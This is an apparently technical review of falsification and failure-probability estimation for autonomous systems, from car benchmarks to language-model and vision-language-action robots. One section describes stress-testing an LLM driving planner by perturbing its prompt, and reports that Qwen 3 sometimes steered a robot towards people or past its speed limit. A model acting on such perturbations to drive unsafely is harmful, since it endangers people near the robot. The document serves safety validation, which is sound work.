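Falsification runs a robot's complete controller, including its neural network, in a simulator and searches for an input that makes the controller violate a stated requirement. Safety proofs usually leave the neural network out because nobody can list everything it might do. The search does not consider how likely an input is, so it can focus on inputs that seem closest to causing a failure. Engineers developed the method for cars and aircraft and have begun to use it on robots that language models control.

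### Scoring a simulated run

Signal temporal logic is a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time. One standard example, known as AT1, concerns a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Its speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

G[0,20] (speed < 120)

Here G means "at every moment in the interval". The logic also gives each run a robustness value, positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if not. Its absolute value is the margin by which the run meets or violates the requirement.

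| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed < 120 at one moment | 120 − speed |
| A at every moment in an interval | Lowest value of A in the interval |
| A at some moment in an interval | Highest value of A in the interval |
| A and B | Lower of the two values |
| A or B | Higher of the two values |
| not A | Value of A with its sign reversed |

In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) work through a run in which a car's speed is 0 at the start, 82.5 after 8.3 seconds and 119.6 after 20 seconds. The margins below the limit of 120 are 120, 37.5 and 0.4. The robustness value is the lowest margin in the whole interval, which is 0.4 in this run. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement covers only the first 20 seconds. In a second run the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, which gives a value of −0.2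 and breaks the requirement.

When a requirement combines conditions, its robustness value can fail to show a near miss. Under another requirement, AT6a, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness value is the higher of −A and B. If the engine peaks at 3,400 revolutions per minute and the early speed peaks at 30, −A is 400 and B is 5, so the value is 400. Raising the early speed to 34 brings the car closer to a violation but doesn't change the value, because engine speeds are much larger numbers than road speeds.

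### The search loop

The user first has to describe the input with a fixed set of numbers. For the car, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven throttle positions and three brake positions, spread evenly over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Choose values for the ten numbers.
2. Simulate the car and compute the robustness value.
3. If the value is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample. Otherwise, use the values found so far to choose the next input.

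Falsification tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Some make random changes to a promising input, some fit a fast approximate model of the system and search that first, and some train a second program to provoke failures. The robustness value guides all of these methods, much as a score function guides splitting. Unlike splitting, though, falsification does not keep track of the probability that each run represents.

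### Easy and hard requirements

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest for verification software. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, and most could use up to 1,500 simulations per trial. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, stopped at 100. ConBO-LS, the search method used for Ψ-TaLiRo's results, shared its 1,500 among all the requirements on the same model.

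The contest has two input formats. The first lets each team choose the shape of the input signals, and the second requires signals that stay constant between sudden jumps. For four requirements for the car, the table shows how many trials found a violation in the second format and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those trials needed. The eighth tool, FalCAuN, does not support this format.

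| Search method | AT1 (speed) | AT2 (engine speed) | AT51 (first gear) | AT54 (fourth gear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.5) | 10 (47.9) |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (22.2) | 10 (13.5) | 10 (31.4) |
| ATheNA | 0 | 10 (83.4) | 10 (85.9) | 10 (119.0) |
| CRLFal | 10 (30.7) | 10 (20.7) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (23.3) |
| FlexiFal | No result | 10 (64.0) | 10 (77.5) | 10 (102.5) |
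| ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (40.4) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (36.4) | 10 (161) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (ConBO-LS) | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (13.7) | 10 (10.1) | 10 (37.4) |

AT2 requires the engine to stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds. So many inputs violate this requirement that a clever search helps little. Only two tools were faster than random sampling, and ForeSee failed to find a violation in three of its ten trials.

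Random sampling found no violation of AT1 in 15,000 simulations. To violate it, the car has to accelerate almost as hard as it can for the full 20 seconds. In the run that peaked at 119.6, the driver kept the throttle fully open for the first three of its seven positions. If six of the numbers describing an input each had to lie in the most extreme tenth of their range, a uniform random draw would meet that condition once in a million attempts on average. More throttle lowers the robustness value, so a search that uses this value to choose its next input can find a violation much sooner.

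### Gear changes

AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into it, and AT54 requires the same for fourth gear. The robustness value measures how far a signal is from its threshold, but these requirements depend on how long the signal lasts. Because gears are whole numbers, the value can take only a few fixed levels. A run that holds first gear for 2.6 seconds nearly violates AT51, yet it can get exactly the same value as a run that holds it for ten.

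ATheNA's team tried to get around this with a score written by an engineer. Their tool averages that score with the robustness value, and on AT51 and AT54 they gave the robustness value a weight of zero. For AT51, the handwritten score rewards hard braking and throttle positions close to 35%, 0% and 50%, which the team worked out by studying the model. Even so, in the prescribed format, ATheNA needed about four times as many simulations as random sampling on AT51 and two and a half times as many on AT54.

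The input format matters even more than the tool. Random sampling broke AT51 in only one of ten trials when signals were chosen freely, and that trial took 923 simulations. With the prescribed jumps, it succeeded in every trial, after about 20 simulations. The car and the requirement were the same in both cases, so how hard a failure is to find depends on how the inputs are generated.

A robot directed by a language model poses the same problem with discrete values. It chooses between options such as "stop" and "go", and its instructions, such as "put the cup on the shelf", cannot be varied continuously. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) review search methods and note that the common optimisers assume inputs from continuous ranges and do not naturally handle discrete ones. Their own method treats the robot's whole surroundings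 as the input, changes one thing at a time, and resimulates only the part of the run that the change affects.

### Part-X and the share of failing inputs

One tool does attach probabilities to its results. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) is meant to provide useful information when a search ends without finding a failure. It starts with the box of all allowed inputs and simulates a few dozen of them. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness value at untried inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Part-X labels the box as safe if the model predicts with high confidence that every value in it is positive, and as failing if the model predicts with high confidence that every value is negative. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half, until it has labelled everything or used up its simulations.

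The main result is the falsification volume:

volume of the failing inputs / volume of the whole box

This is the probability of failure if inputs are drawn uniformly from the box, but real drivers don't choose inputs that way. Inputs close to twenty seconds of full throttle take up a tiny part of the box, but a driver joining a motorway might produce one. Part-X also gives a 95% confidence interval for the volume, whose reliability depends on how well the Gaussian processes fit.

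The contest results can be used to check Part-X's estimates, because random sampling estimates the same volume directly. On AT2 with freely chosen signals, random sampling found ten violations in 76 simulations, or 13%, and Part-X gave an interval of 9.5% to 18%. Part-X did much worse on the gear requirements. On AT51 in the prescribed format, random sampling suggests about 5%, while Part-X gave 22% to 59%. On AT52, the matching requirement for second gear, random sampling suggests 1.3%, but Part-X gave an upper bound of zero, even though it had found violations in all ten of its trials.

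Scores that jump between fixed levels are a likely cause, since Part-X assumes that the robustness value is continuous within small regions. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because Part-X also gave an upper bound of zero for a requirement on the distances between five cars. Those distances vary smoothly, and Part-X had found violations in every trial in the prescribed format. Khandait and colleagues report the intervals without analysing them.

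Part-X also assumes that the same input always produces the same run. A language model that samples its tokens breaks this assumption, because the same input can pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

### The most likely failure

A search for the lowest robustness value tends to find absurd failures. For the drone in the corridor, it would return the most violent gusts the simulator allows, because they drive the drone deepest into the wall. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many settings a failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no controller could prevent the crash. They therefore look for the most likely failure, which means finding the disturbances x₁, x₂, … that end in a failure and maximise

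Σ ln p(xₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, and p is a model of how likely each disturbance is. For the drone, the answer would be close to the cheapest path to the wall.

The search uses reinforcement learning. At each step, a program picks the disturbances and receives their log probability as a reward, so less likely disturbances give a lower reward. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the standard reward also subtracts the distance by which a run missed the failure, which steers the search towards near misses. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. A variant runs a new system alongside an older one and looks for cases where only the new one fails.

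Because this method has a model of the disturbances, it comes closer to estimating a failure probability than ordinary falsification does. When the disturbances are discrete, the probability of the path it finds is a lower bound on p. The bound is usually very loose, since a system can fail along many other paths that are each slightly less likely.

### Stress-testing a language model that drives

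*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) adapted the method to language models. In the main experiment, a model drives a car on a simulated highway. It reads a description of the traffic and chooses to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers freeze the simulation at one moment and vary only the prompt. They can ask for a cautious or an aggressive style, hide up to three of the four kinds of sensor reading, leave out the worked examples, add noise to the numbers, and shuffle the order of the details. These options give 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 versions of the prompt.

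A tree search decides which versions to try, and the model answers each one five times. Under two of the three scoring rules, a version scores highly if the five answers disagree, and under the third, if it leads to bad driving. On average across 20 traffic situations, Llama 3.2 gave at least three different answers to about 60% of the versions, Dolphin 3.0 to about 52% and Qwen 3 to about 24%. Searches that covered only a quarter of the versions found similar percentages.

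These scores no longer include likelihood, the central idea of the original method. The search treats a lost position sensor and a shuffled sentence alike, though one may happen every day and the other almost never. Chakraborty and colleagues mention that a user could penalise unlikely sensor failures. Five answers per version are also far too few to reveal rare choices.

The team tried the same approach on two other tasks, with preliminary results. In one, a robot moves through a crowd, and many changes to the prompt made Qwen 3 steer the robot away from its goal, turn it towards people or exceed its speed limit. The other task was landing a lunar lander in random wind.

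### Failure-seeking tests for robot models

The input to a vision-language-action model includes the scene in front of the camera. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on one simulated task, picking up an object. Each test places one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a sponge, at some position and angle on a table. The tester begins with scenes that differ as much as possible from each other. Once the results include both a success and a failure, the tester trains a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) to predict which scenes will make the robot fail. In the simpler of the two versions, the tester then draws a set of new scenes, sorts them by how much they differ from earlier ones, and runs the first one in which the classifier predicts failure. The tester retrains the classifier after every test.

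| Model | Failures with random scenes | Failures with the best guided method |
|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% | 97.5% |

Each figure is an average over ten repetitions of 200 tests. The largest gain, for GR00T-N1.6, is 29.7 percentage points, which raises the number of failures found in 200 tests from about 71 to about 131, an 83% increase. Nearly all of the gain came from the classifier, since choosing varied scenes without it raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points over random scenes.

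Kanwal and colleagues write that the success rate of GR00T-N1.6 dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%. It dropped because the tests became harder, not because the robot became worse, and the tests kept changing as the classifier learned. Only the first failure rate, 35.6%, estimates a failure probability, and it applies to scenes drawn at random from that table. The later rate, 65.3%, depends on how the tests were chosen as much as on the robot.

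The method also relies on failures being common. If they are very rare, the classifier will have none to learn from, and the search will keep choosing varied scenes until it ends. A graded score, such as how far the gripper was from closing on the object, might help, but the classifier learns only from whether each run succeeded or failed.

### Language models as the searcher

Two tools from 2026 have a language model propose the inputs. One is GLLMPro, which the contest table lists as breaking AT1 on the first simulation in every trial. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness values of earlier attempts, and GPT-5 suggests up to eight new inputs at a time.

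Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and published it in September. It also gives the model a record of how the outputs changed over time and when the robustness value arose. With GPT-5-mini and at most 100 simulations per trial, it matched or beat every tool from the 2025 contest on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, the first input it tried was a counterexample in all ten trials.

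A language model can use the words in the prompt to choose inputs for its first simulation, whereas an ordinary optimiser starts with no information. For AT1, one open model wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed the requirement and the names of the inputs, leaving only numbered ranges and scores, the smaller GPT-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one trial of ten. With the names and the requirement included, it succeeded in every trial, after 1.4 simulations on average. Some of this improvement could come from memory of the car model, which has been a public benchmark for about a decade.

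The advantage disappeared on the gear requirements. With GPT-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of AT51 or AT54, and with the open model gpt-oss-20b it found one only for AT54, in one trial of ten. GLLMPro needed more simulations than random sampling on both requirements. Knowing what a throttle does is little help in predicting which pattern of pedal movements will make a gearbox shift twice within 2.5 seconds, and the flat robustness values gave the model almost no information for correcting its guesses. The method is also slow. For the car, each round with GPT-5-mini took 82 seconds on average, so the method makes most sense when the simulations themselves take a long time to run.

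None of these contest systems uses a language model to make decisions. Still, a household robot's failures often depend on what kinds of objects are around it, such as a glass door or a bottle of bleach next to the juice. A language model could propose such scenes when a numerical optimiser has no parameters to vary.

### What a search can establish

Finding one failure shows that the failure probability is above zero under any reference distribution that includes it. With continuous inputs, any exact setting of the pedals has probability zero. But if the robustness value is −0.2 and changes smoothly, slightly different settings will fail too, and together they have a positive probability wherever the distribution covers them. The size of that probability remains unknown, since full throttle for 20 seconds could occur in one drive in ten or one in a billion.

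An unsuccessful search shows much less, unless it sampled at random. None of the 15,000 random simulations of AT1 broke the requirement, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2 in 10,000 uniformly drawn inputs break it. The same number of guided simulations would not give a bound, because a guided search chooses each input based on earlier results. Its runs are therefore not independent samples from a fixed distribution, and they may all fall in one region of inputs that contains no failures.

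Further assumptions can supply a bound. If we know a limit on how fast the robustness value can change between inputs, a run that passes by a wide enough margin shows that nearby inputs pass too. Even then, the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of input variables. If each run covered a block one-fifth as wide as the box in every direction, covering a box with ten input variables would take 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, runs. Nobody has such a limit for a language model's behaviour, since changing one word in the prompt may be enough to change its action.

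The steam condenser in the contest shows that a search can miss failures that exist. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. In 2026, no tool that tried to break this requirement succeeded, and with freely chosen signals Part-X put the upper bound on the failing share at zero. The benchmark was unchanged from 2025, when FReaK, a tool that did not enter in 2026, broke the requirement in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average.

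## Estimating failure probabilities of robots

A falsification tool can show that a robot can fail, but estimating how often it will fail also requires knowing where randomness enters a run, which depends on how the model turns its output into motion. In many current robots, the randomness is Gaussian noise, so these robots are the main exception to the rule that methods for continuous systems fit language-model agents badly.

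### Tokens, noise and plans

| What the model outputs | Where its randomness enters | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Action tokens | Each token | Importance sampling with token probabilities |
| Continuous motions | Gaussian noise at the start of each motion | Importance sampling with shifted noise, splitting |
| A plan for a separate controller | The tokens of the plan, then any noise in the controller | Weighted plans, then a continuous method for each plan |

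A model that samples action tokens can be treated statistically as a language model whose vocabulary is actions. If each movement takes seven tokens and a run has 200 movements, the importance weight is a product of 1,400 ratios, one per token. The proposal could be a retrained copy of the model, like the one Yang and colleagues use, though they tested theirs only on text. Action tokens have an advantage over words because they stand for numbers. "Move 11 millimetres" and "move 12 millimetres" have similar consequences, so the arm's distance from a hazard can be a sensible score. A token that opens the gripper is an exception because it can make a previously safe run fail in one step, for example by dropping a cup.

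Many newer models produce motions by flow matching. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, describe how this works. The model draws a list of independent Gaussian numbers, a₀, with one number for every joint or direction at each of the next H time steps. A neural network then moves this list gradually towards a usable motion:

da/dk = v(a, k, observation)

Here k runs from 0 to 1, and v is the velocity the network predicts. The result, a₁, is a chunk of H actions. The robot performs the first few, takes new camera images and starts again with fresh noise. To train the network, *GUARD* (2026) takes a recorded motion a₁ and random noise a₀, picks a point on the straight line between them, and teaches the network to output a₁ − a₀ at that point.

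Once the model has drawn a₀, nothing else in the chunk is random. A tester can therefore treat the noise as a disturbance, like the gusts that push the drone, and shift it towards failure. If the shift is m, the chunk's weight is

exp(−m·a₀ + |m|²/2)

The weight can be calculated without the probability density of the finished motion, which is hard to compute. The number of noise values also matters little if the tester knows which direction to shift them. Twenty chunks of 16 actions, with seven numbers per action, use 2,240 Gaussian numbers, but the spread of the weights depends on the length of the total shift. In the earlier random walk, that length was 5, and about 570 runs gave a relative error of 10%.

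Splitting also suits these models because copies of a run diverge as soon as each draws noise for its next chunk. The saved state must include which objects are touching.

Diffusion policies also start from Gaussian noise and remove it in steps. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this process as a stochastic differential equation. When the sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise at each step, the tester has more numbers to shift but still knows their density. The tester has to use the right density for each model. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) notes that earlier flow-matching models draw noise from one fixed distribution, whereas its own model learns several. Some developers may reuse the same noise every time, as Seligmann and colleagues suggest for robots that don't need varied behaviour. The model is then deterministic, as with greedy decoding, and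 only the surroundings are random.

Some failures are abrupt even when the noise is Gaussian. A model that has learned to reach around a bottle on either side may switch sides after a tiny change in the noise. A finger can catch the rim of a cup or miss it by a millimetre. Near the point where the outcome switches, the chance of failure changes sharply, and a distance score becomes less useful.

In a layered system, a language model writes a plan and a separate controller carries it out. The failure probability is then

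p = Σ P(plan) × P(failure | plan)

If the planner very rarely picks the wrong shelf, splitting on the arm's motion will usually miss the failures that follow, just as it missed the drone's reversed sensor. The tester can instead force the wrong plan, as with a single dangerous token, and multiply the resulting failure rate by the plan's probability. If the planner writes the plan directly, the tester can easily compute that probability from the token probabilities. If the planner reasons first, many chains of reasoning can lead to the same plan, and the tester has to estimate their total probability by sampling.

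*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) estimates the success probability of whole sequences of robot skills and extends this to tasks specified in language. It uses the estimates to choose feasible plans, which requires much less accuracy than estimating the probability of rare failures. An error of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters when choosing between plans that succeed 90% and 95% of the time, but it is 1,000 times as large as a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

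### Disturbances that depend on the state

Most research on rare failures of moving machines comes from driving. In 2019 and 2020, Norden, O'Kelly, Sinha and others used random walks through simulated failures to estimate crash probabilities. Feng and colleagues published a test in 2021 that combined natural traffic with adversarial manoeuvres by other vehicles, and in 2023 they used reinforcement learning to concentrate on safety-critical moments. These methods dealt with the behaviour of traffic around a car rather than language models.

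Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, developed a more general method. At every step of a simulation, a neural network reads the current state and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, from which the tester draws the next disturbance. The weight of a run is

∏ d(disturbance | state) / q(disturbance | state)

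where d is the original distribution and q the network's.

The network should learn to generate the disturbances that cause failures, but at first it has almost no examples. The method replaces the yes-or-no test for failure with a score that rises smoothly as a run gets closer to failing. It keeps a set of runs and repeatedly draws a possible replacement for each one from the network, accepting it with probability min(1, new weight/old weight), where the weights include this score. It then retrains the network on the runs it has kept. The final estimate uses the original yes-or-no test and every run drawn along the way.

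The tests covered a pendulum that must stay upright, a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, and an F-16 fighter pulling out of a dive. Each estimate used 50,000 runs. The table gives the average size of the error, relative to the true probability, over ten estimates.

| System | Failure probability | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
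|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

By a rough calculation, direct Monte Carlo would need 20 to 180 times as many runs to match the last column. The true advantage on the pendulum may be larger, because its reference probability is uncertain by about 7%. That reference came from ten million direct runs, only about 200 of which failed.

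The pendulum also shows why the proposal has to depend on the state. The cross-entropy method used the same altered distribution at every step and pushed the pendulum only one way. Because this covered only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall, the estimates were close to each other but about half the true value. The state-dependent proposal pushes the pendulum in whichever direction it is already leaning, so it finds falls in both directions.

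These systems had between 2 and 13 state variables and ran for at most 200 steps. The method assumes continuous disturbances, so it could in principle shift the noise of a flow-matching robot. The network would then have to take camera images and an instruction as input instead of at most 13 numbers, and Delecki and colleagues did not test it on inputs like these.

### Work since 2024

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, avoided importance weights altogether. In this 2025 paper, reinforcement learning first finds a likely failure, as in adaptive stress testing. A random walk then starts from that failure and visits other runs. The method relies on an identity from physics, which can be written as

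ln p = −∫ D(λ) dλ, integrated from λ = 0 to infinity

D(λ) is the average distance to failure among runs drawn with probability proportional to P × exp(−λ × distance). At λ = 0 these are ordinary runs, and as λ grows, the share of failing runs approaches 1. The algorithm picks many values of λ at random, estimates D at each one with a random walk, and adds up the results.

The first test used a drone whose altitude drifts at random for five steps. The drone fails if it sinks more than 15 metres. The exact failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹². The method estimated 8.6 × 10⁻¹² from about ten million runs, whereas direct Monte Carlo would need about 100 billion runs to produce one failure. The reported standard error was a factor of about 1.8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average. One possible reason is that every walk starts from a failing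 run, where the distance is zero, and the algorithm keeps these early samples, which makes D too small.

This example is too easy to show that the method is needed. Adding a downward push of 3 metres to every step and reweighting would give a relative error of 10% from about 800 runs. The method is meant for systems where nobody knows which way to push, and the second test is closer to such a system. In that test, a programming mistake left a hovering drone uncorrected along two diagonal strips. Ten million direct runs produced no failures, but reinforcement learning found the strips. Lipkis and Agogino report sampled failures for this drone but not a failure probability.

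Their method requires all randomness to lie outside the system under test. A flow-matching robot can meet this condition if the tester treats its initial noise, a₀, as part of the environment. The tester can do the same with the random numbers that a token-sampling model uses, but a tiny change in one of them can select a different token.

Other researchers have extended importance sampling itself. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds proposal distributions for long lists of disturbances by letting the distributions vary strongly in only a few directions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs.

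Several groups now generate disturbances with the kind of denoising network used to generate images. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared such a network with the cross-entropy method on four driving scenarios. In one scenario, the network scored 0.43 for coverage of the true failures, against 0.24 for the cross-entropy method, which produced too many unlikely crashes. These networks produce varied failures but don't directly provide the probability densities needed to compute importance weights. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) shows that, in theory, steering such a network with a predicted robustness value is a form of importance sampling.

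*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies two search methods to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts its measured position. Two thousand direct runs produced no collisions. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a denoising network did so in 3.1%, with much more plausible noise. Both percentages were measured under altered noise, and the paper does not reweight them to the original noise, so they do not estimate the truck's collision probability. Only the direct runs bound that probability, at below about 0.15% with 95% confidence.

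By contrast, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* does weight its results. It tests a simulated four-legged robot on terrain chosen at each step from 10,000 kinds of bump and hollow. A small network predicts which terrain is dangerous, and the test selects that terrain more often. When the product of the weights passes a limit, the test returns to uniform sampling. The estimated failure probability was 3.58 × 10⁻⁴. At least 681 of 119,920 weighted runs failed, compared with about 43 expected from direct sampling. The robot's controller is a small neural network, not a language model.

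### Sampling near the boundary

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested robot arms controlled by a conventional program in two stages of simulation. The first stage ran 20,000 attempts to pick up and place an object, 10,000 on each of two arms, with friction, mass, object size and other conditions spread evenly over their ranges. The second stage ran 10,000 more attempts on one of the arms, a Franka Panda, under conditions where the first stage suggested a success rate between 30% and 70%. Because the second stage selected conditions this way, its failure rate does not estimate the probability of failure over the full ranges.

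In the first stage, the Franka failed in 66.7% of attempts, which estimates its failure probability under conditions spread evenly over the chosen ranges. In the second stage it failed in 36.1%, but this rate depends on where Kim chose to sample. The pooled rate of 51.4% is the average of the two. It would have been about 46% with twice as many attempts in the second stage, even though the arm would be no better.

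Weights could correct this, because the test sets the conditions, so the probability of choosing each one can be calculated. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a weighted method that shifts its sampling towards failures as it learns and keeps the full history of its proposals. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased for any number of runs. Kim uses the pooled attempts to train a model of which conditions are risky, and sampling near the boundary helped slightly with that training.

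For a very reliable robot, the boundary would be the wrong place to look. If conditions x occur with probability P(x) and cause failure with probability p(x), the estimate of p varies least when the test samples in proportion to

P(x) × √p(x)

Conditions with a 50% failure rate may be so rare in normal use that they add almost nothing to the robot's overall failure probability, while common conditions with a failure rate of one in a million can add far more.

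### When the simulator leaves something out

Suppose a simulation estimates a robot's failure probability at 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of 10%. If faults missing from the simulator, such as a loose camera mount, cause failures in one run in 10,000, the true probability is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate is about 100 times too low, and running more simulations would make it more precise without correcting this error.

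The truck test shows how this can happen. Warner and colleagues model sensor noise with a Gaussian that represents the largest errors the safety requirement allows, rather than measuring real noise. They argue that a sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe. But their model draws a new error at every step, so errors tend to cancel. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the chance that 100 of them average at least 1 metre in a given direction is about 10⁻²³. A badly mounted sensor could be off by 1 metre in the same direction throughout a journey. If one truck in 10,000 had such a sensor, the simulation would understate the probability of this kind of error by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

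Results can also change from one simulator to another. Kim fine-tuned the robot model GR00T N1.6 on a standard set of tasks, and it succeeded in 97.65% of tests in the simulator MuJoCo. The same model failed all 68 tests in another simulator, Isaac Sim. So did six other models, while a conventional controller succeeded every time.

Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators, but the objects, tables and camera positions also changed. Kim notes that, in earlier work within a single simulator, models' success rates fell from above 90% to almost zero when testers moved objects or reworded instructions. Seven models failed even the easiest scenes, which could also indicate a fault in the software that passes images to the models and converts their outputs into motion. The conventional controller does not rule out such a fault, because it does not need the images or the models'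 outputs.

The paper's first version, *Adaptive Failure Discovery for Safe Robot Policy Deployment via Two-Stage Boundary-Focused Sampling* (2026), reported a 30.9% success rate for a model called Octo-Small, based on a program that imitated how the model was expected to behave. When Kim later ran the model itself, it succeeded in none of the 68 tests.

Paired trials can measure the gap between simulator and world. The tester sets up a real scene, rebuilds it in the simulator, and runs the same model in both. Only pairs with different outcomes contribute to the gap, so

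|p(real) − p(simulated)| ≤ P(the two outcomes differ)

Pairing real trials with simulated ones also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of real trials. The tester runs a very large number of simulations to find the simulated failure rate, then adds the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the pairs. If a robot fails in 10% of runs and the outcomes differ in 2% of pairs, 500 pairs give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 500 real trials alone.

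This advantage disappears for rare failures. If the outcomes agree in all 500 pairs, the rule of three limits the gap to about 0.6%, which is 6,000 times as large as 10⁻⁶. Limiting the gap to 10⁻⁶ would take three million pairs without a disagreement, but three million real runs without a failure would limit the failure probability itself to 10⁻⁶ without a simulator. Choosing scenes by importance sampling may not help. The simulator can identify scenes where its own failures are common, but a problem such as a loose camera mount may be just as likely in other scenes.

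A learned video simulator replaces the physics program with a neural network trained on recordings of robots. The network predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's motion. This could make the simulation look more like reality and reproduce effects that are hard to program, such as cloth crumpling. But the network can only learn from events in its recordings, and even 100,000 recorded runs would probably not include a fault with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per run. The network also makes prediction errors. If a cup sometimes vanishes from the predicted video and the grader counts this as a drop, these false failures can outnumber the real ones, as a grader's false alarms can. A simulator could have either problem and still closely match reality on common failures.

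### Estimates on real robots

No one appears to have published an estimate of the probability of a very rare failure of a language-model robot on hardware. The closest result comes from the same paper as the four-legged robot and concerns a robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. The arm runs π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model that uses flow matching. The researchers chose 50 starting positions, favouring those that a risk model rated as dangerous, and weighted the outcomes. They estimated a failure rate of 11.15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.2% to 16.7%.

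The weights were uneven, with an effective sample size of only 12.4. The interval is still about as narrow as 140 direct trials would give, because only the weights of failing runs affect the error. With so few trials, however, the interval itself is uncertain. The method changed the position of the objects but did not change the model's Gaussian noise, so it could not have raised the frequency of failures that depend on an unlucky draw of that noise.

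Hardware tests usually include too few runs to provide much information about rare failures. Seligmann and colleagues ran each of their models about 80 times on each real task. Even if none of those runs had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been almost 4%. A bound of 10⁻⁶ requires three million failure-free runs. At one minute per run, these would take 100 robots three weeks of continuous operation, not counting the time to reset each scene. Any change to the model would require repeating all the runs.
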